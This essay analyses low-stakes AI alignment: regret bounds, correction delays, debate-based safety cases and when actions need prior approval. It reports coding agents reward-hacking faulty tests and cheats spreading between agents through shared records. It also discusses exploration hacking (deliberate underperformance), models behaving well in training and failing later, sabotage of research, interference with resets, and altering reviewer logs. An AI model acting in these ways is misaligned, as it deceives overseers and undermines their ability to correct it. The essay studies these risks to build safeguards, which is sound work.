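Learning becomes possible again if the effects of an action last for at most m rounds. The learner can then hold each action for longer than m rounds and learn from the average result. In the server hall, this would mean keeping a setting long enough for the heat left by the previous one to disappear. Learning is slower this way. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over 10,000 decisions, that is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

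Qiu and colleagues also study losses that depend on recent decisions. With the other constants fixed, their bound for a long memory grows in proportion to the memory's length. If heat lingers for 30 decisions, the bound is about 30 times as large as it would be if heat didn't linger. Christiano's k√T grows in the same way with the time a correction takes.

When the first mistake is permanent, Christiano's definition instead counts the whole future loss against the first action, so ρ is nearly as large as T. The bound then exceeds everything at stake, which correctly shows that the situation is not low-stakes.

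### A single irreversible act

The average loss per decision can be low even when the loss at the start is large. Before the first correction takes effect, k decisions can each lose up to ρ, for a total of up to ρk. For one controller, ρk is 300 units. For a hundred, it is 30,000, and no learning algorithm can reduce that figure. The standard results show that adding copies need not raise the average loss per decision, but it does raise the possible loss in one half-hour. Christiano's condition is that ρk be small compared with the total value at stake.

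Running more copies can also change ρ. Suppose a website runs in all hundred halls and can survive the loss of 20 but not of 21. The 21st failure then does far more harm than any of the first 20. Measuring ρ in a single hall would not reveal this. Christiano treats low stakes as a fact about the situation the system faces, but developers help create that situation when they decide how many copies to run.

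Some actions make ρ enormous even for one copy. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, told Filan he thinks a very intelligent system with almost any influence over the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a few actions. A perfect training signal would not prevent this, because the system could behave well throughout training and fail later.

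A learning agent might fail when it detects that it is no longer in training, or at random and very rarely. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 decisions, there is about a 10% chance of seeing it in 10,000 decisions. A hundred controllers that each make 10,000 decisions a week would produce about ten such faults in that week. Training can deal with the faults afterwards if each is an inefficient cooling setting, but it comes too late if one of them deletes the only copy of a hospital's records.

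The usual guarantees for learning agents don't help limit the harm done before a review takes effect. Plaut and colleagues point out that most of them assume every mistake is recoverable and rely on the agent trying essentially every kind of behaviour.

### Errors that spread

A few bad decisions do little harm in a low-stakes setting. But if agents share their work, they can copy one another's mistakes, and the bad decisions can multiply long before anyone retrains the agents.

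Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested coding agents for reward hacking. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

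In the main experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked each solution and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance.

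Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

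Given the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. The experiment did not vary when the warning came, but a later warning is more likely to come after the cheat has been accepted, so a slow correction may also be less effective.

Other groups of agents may not behave like this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But the models' parameters never changed. The cheating spread entirely through what the agents read, so it could keep spreading while the models were being retrained.

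Whether a mistake dies out or takes over depends on how it competes with honest work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analyse chains in which each agent learns from solutions that passed the tests at the previous step. In a simplified version, each agent sees m such solutions, copies a single cheat with probability θ, and otherwise passes the tests with probability u. If a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, the share at the next step is about

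x × mθ/u

Suppose agents see five solutions and copy a cheat 10% of the time. On easy tasks, where honest work passes 80% of the time, the share of cheats is multiplied by 0.63 at each step, so they die out. On hard tasks, where honest work passes 30% of the time, the share is multiplied by 1.67 and grows from 0.1% to about 17% in ten steps. Delay has a far larger effect here than in the learning bounds because the growth compounds.

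In experiments with chains of agents, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that started it had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and the agents justified it alongside their code more often and more persuasively. Code review reduced how many cheats got through, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

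Christiano's worst case already allows every decision before the correction to be wrong, so it still holds when bad decisions spread from one agent to another, but the spread makes it more likely. It also means that the harm a bad decision does in a test of a single agent is a poor guide to the harm it can do in a group.

### Harm that no single review reveals

Christiano himself raises the obvious objection to the low-stakes setting, that many fears about AI concern abrupt and irreversible acts. He replies that a situation can be very risky even if every decision is low-stakes. His example is a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and many small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing. The damage would build up through many small changes, none of which anybody recognised as harmful.

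In the server hall, a controller might save electricity by switching the pumps on and off more often. Each switch wears the pumps slightly, but the reviewer checks only temperature and electricity use. If each decision causes 0.05 units of wear, a hundred controllers cause 50,000 units in a week, while every reviewed decision looks like a saving. Faster review would not help, because the reviewer would just approve the same decisions sooner.

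Some versions of the bound include this kind of error. If the training objective is wrong in a share ε′ of cases, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest a total of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term shrinks per decision over time, while the second stays at 0.1 units per decision when ρ = 10 and ε′ = 1%. With the tighter √(kT) in the first term and k = 30, the two are equal after 300,000 decisions, or about seven months. After that, a more accurate objective is worth more than a shorter delay.

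Training may also fail to remove a fault after reviewers recognise it. Ziegler's team tried to build a filter that would stop a story-writing model from adding injuries. People searched for sentences that fooled the filter, and the team trained it on those failures. Ziegler called the results a little disappointing. The filter became better at resisting the kinds of attack used in training, but its reliability on ordinary text did not measurably improve.

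A more capable system could avoid learning a behaviour through *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately doesn't try some highly rewarded behaviour so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues consider the lack of a reliable way to rule this out a major gap in their argument.

### The low-stakes argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Their main worry is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by producing false results.

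The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre.

To train the agent, developers have two AI systems debate whether its answers are right. A model that imitates human judges decides the winner. The debates continue after deployment and cover every action, with retraining every k steps. The safety case tries to establish four claims:

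1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well is honest in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during deployment.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The low-stakes argument supports the last two. The fourth also depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions to succeed. If errors are independent, a run has ten bad actions on average, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. If errors instead cluster, so that one run in ten contains 100 bad actions and the others contain none, the error rate is still 1% but the chance of sabotage is one in ten. The clustering that Vaid found among agents that read one another's work would therefore weaken this part of the case,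 even if the measured error rate were accurate.

Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent might also coordinate without communicating, since they are based on the same system.

The finished paper gets a stricter check. Developers train a version of the model to examine the paper, run several debates, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a false result, all five debates in a set of five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if the judges share a blind spot, all five could miss it.

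This design restores the pause where it matters most, by withholding the paper from the outside world until the check is over. Inside the datacentre, the agent keeps working while training catches up, and the next run starts from a reset environment. This works because research can usually wait, so it wouldn't work for a controller whose every action affects a live server hall.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques and fails in high-stakes settings. One of their ideas for extending it is to apply the same kind of training to proposed actions before the agent carries out any of them.

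*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general for rarely considering how to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate-based case partly addresses this, since the agent's training never stops. But the case's central quantities can change after approval. If the company runs ten times as many copies of the agent or gives it more powerful tools, k or ρ rises, and somebody has to redo the calculation.

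### What still needs approval first

Later correction is enough only when the harm possible before it arrives is tolerable. Some actions fail this test whatever the average error rate. They need approval first, or a standing rule for emergencies that cannot wait:

- **Irreversible and serious acts**, such as deleting the last backup, publishing private data or operating machinery that could injure someone.
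- **Acts that weaken correction**, such as switching off training or altering the logs that reviewers read.
- **Acts that increase the number of uncorrected decisions**, such as starting more copies of the agent.
- **Acts that tell other agents to rely on something**, such as marking work as accepted in a shared record. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

Developers can also limit the harm from new behaviour without approving every decision. If they first install a new controller in five of the hundred halls, it makes 150 decisions before the first review takes effect and can lose at most 1,500 units instead of 30,000. But the other halls get any improvement later, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would almost certainly not appear in the first 150.

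Approving decisions in advance does little to prevent slow deterioration, because a reviewer who can't see the harm in a decision will approve it. Such deterioration calls for regular checks on totals, such as the wear on all the pumps over a month, by people who did not choose what the controller optimises.
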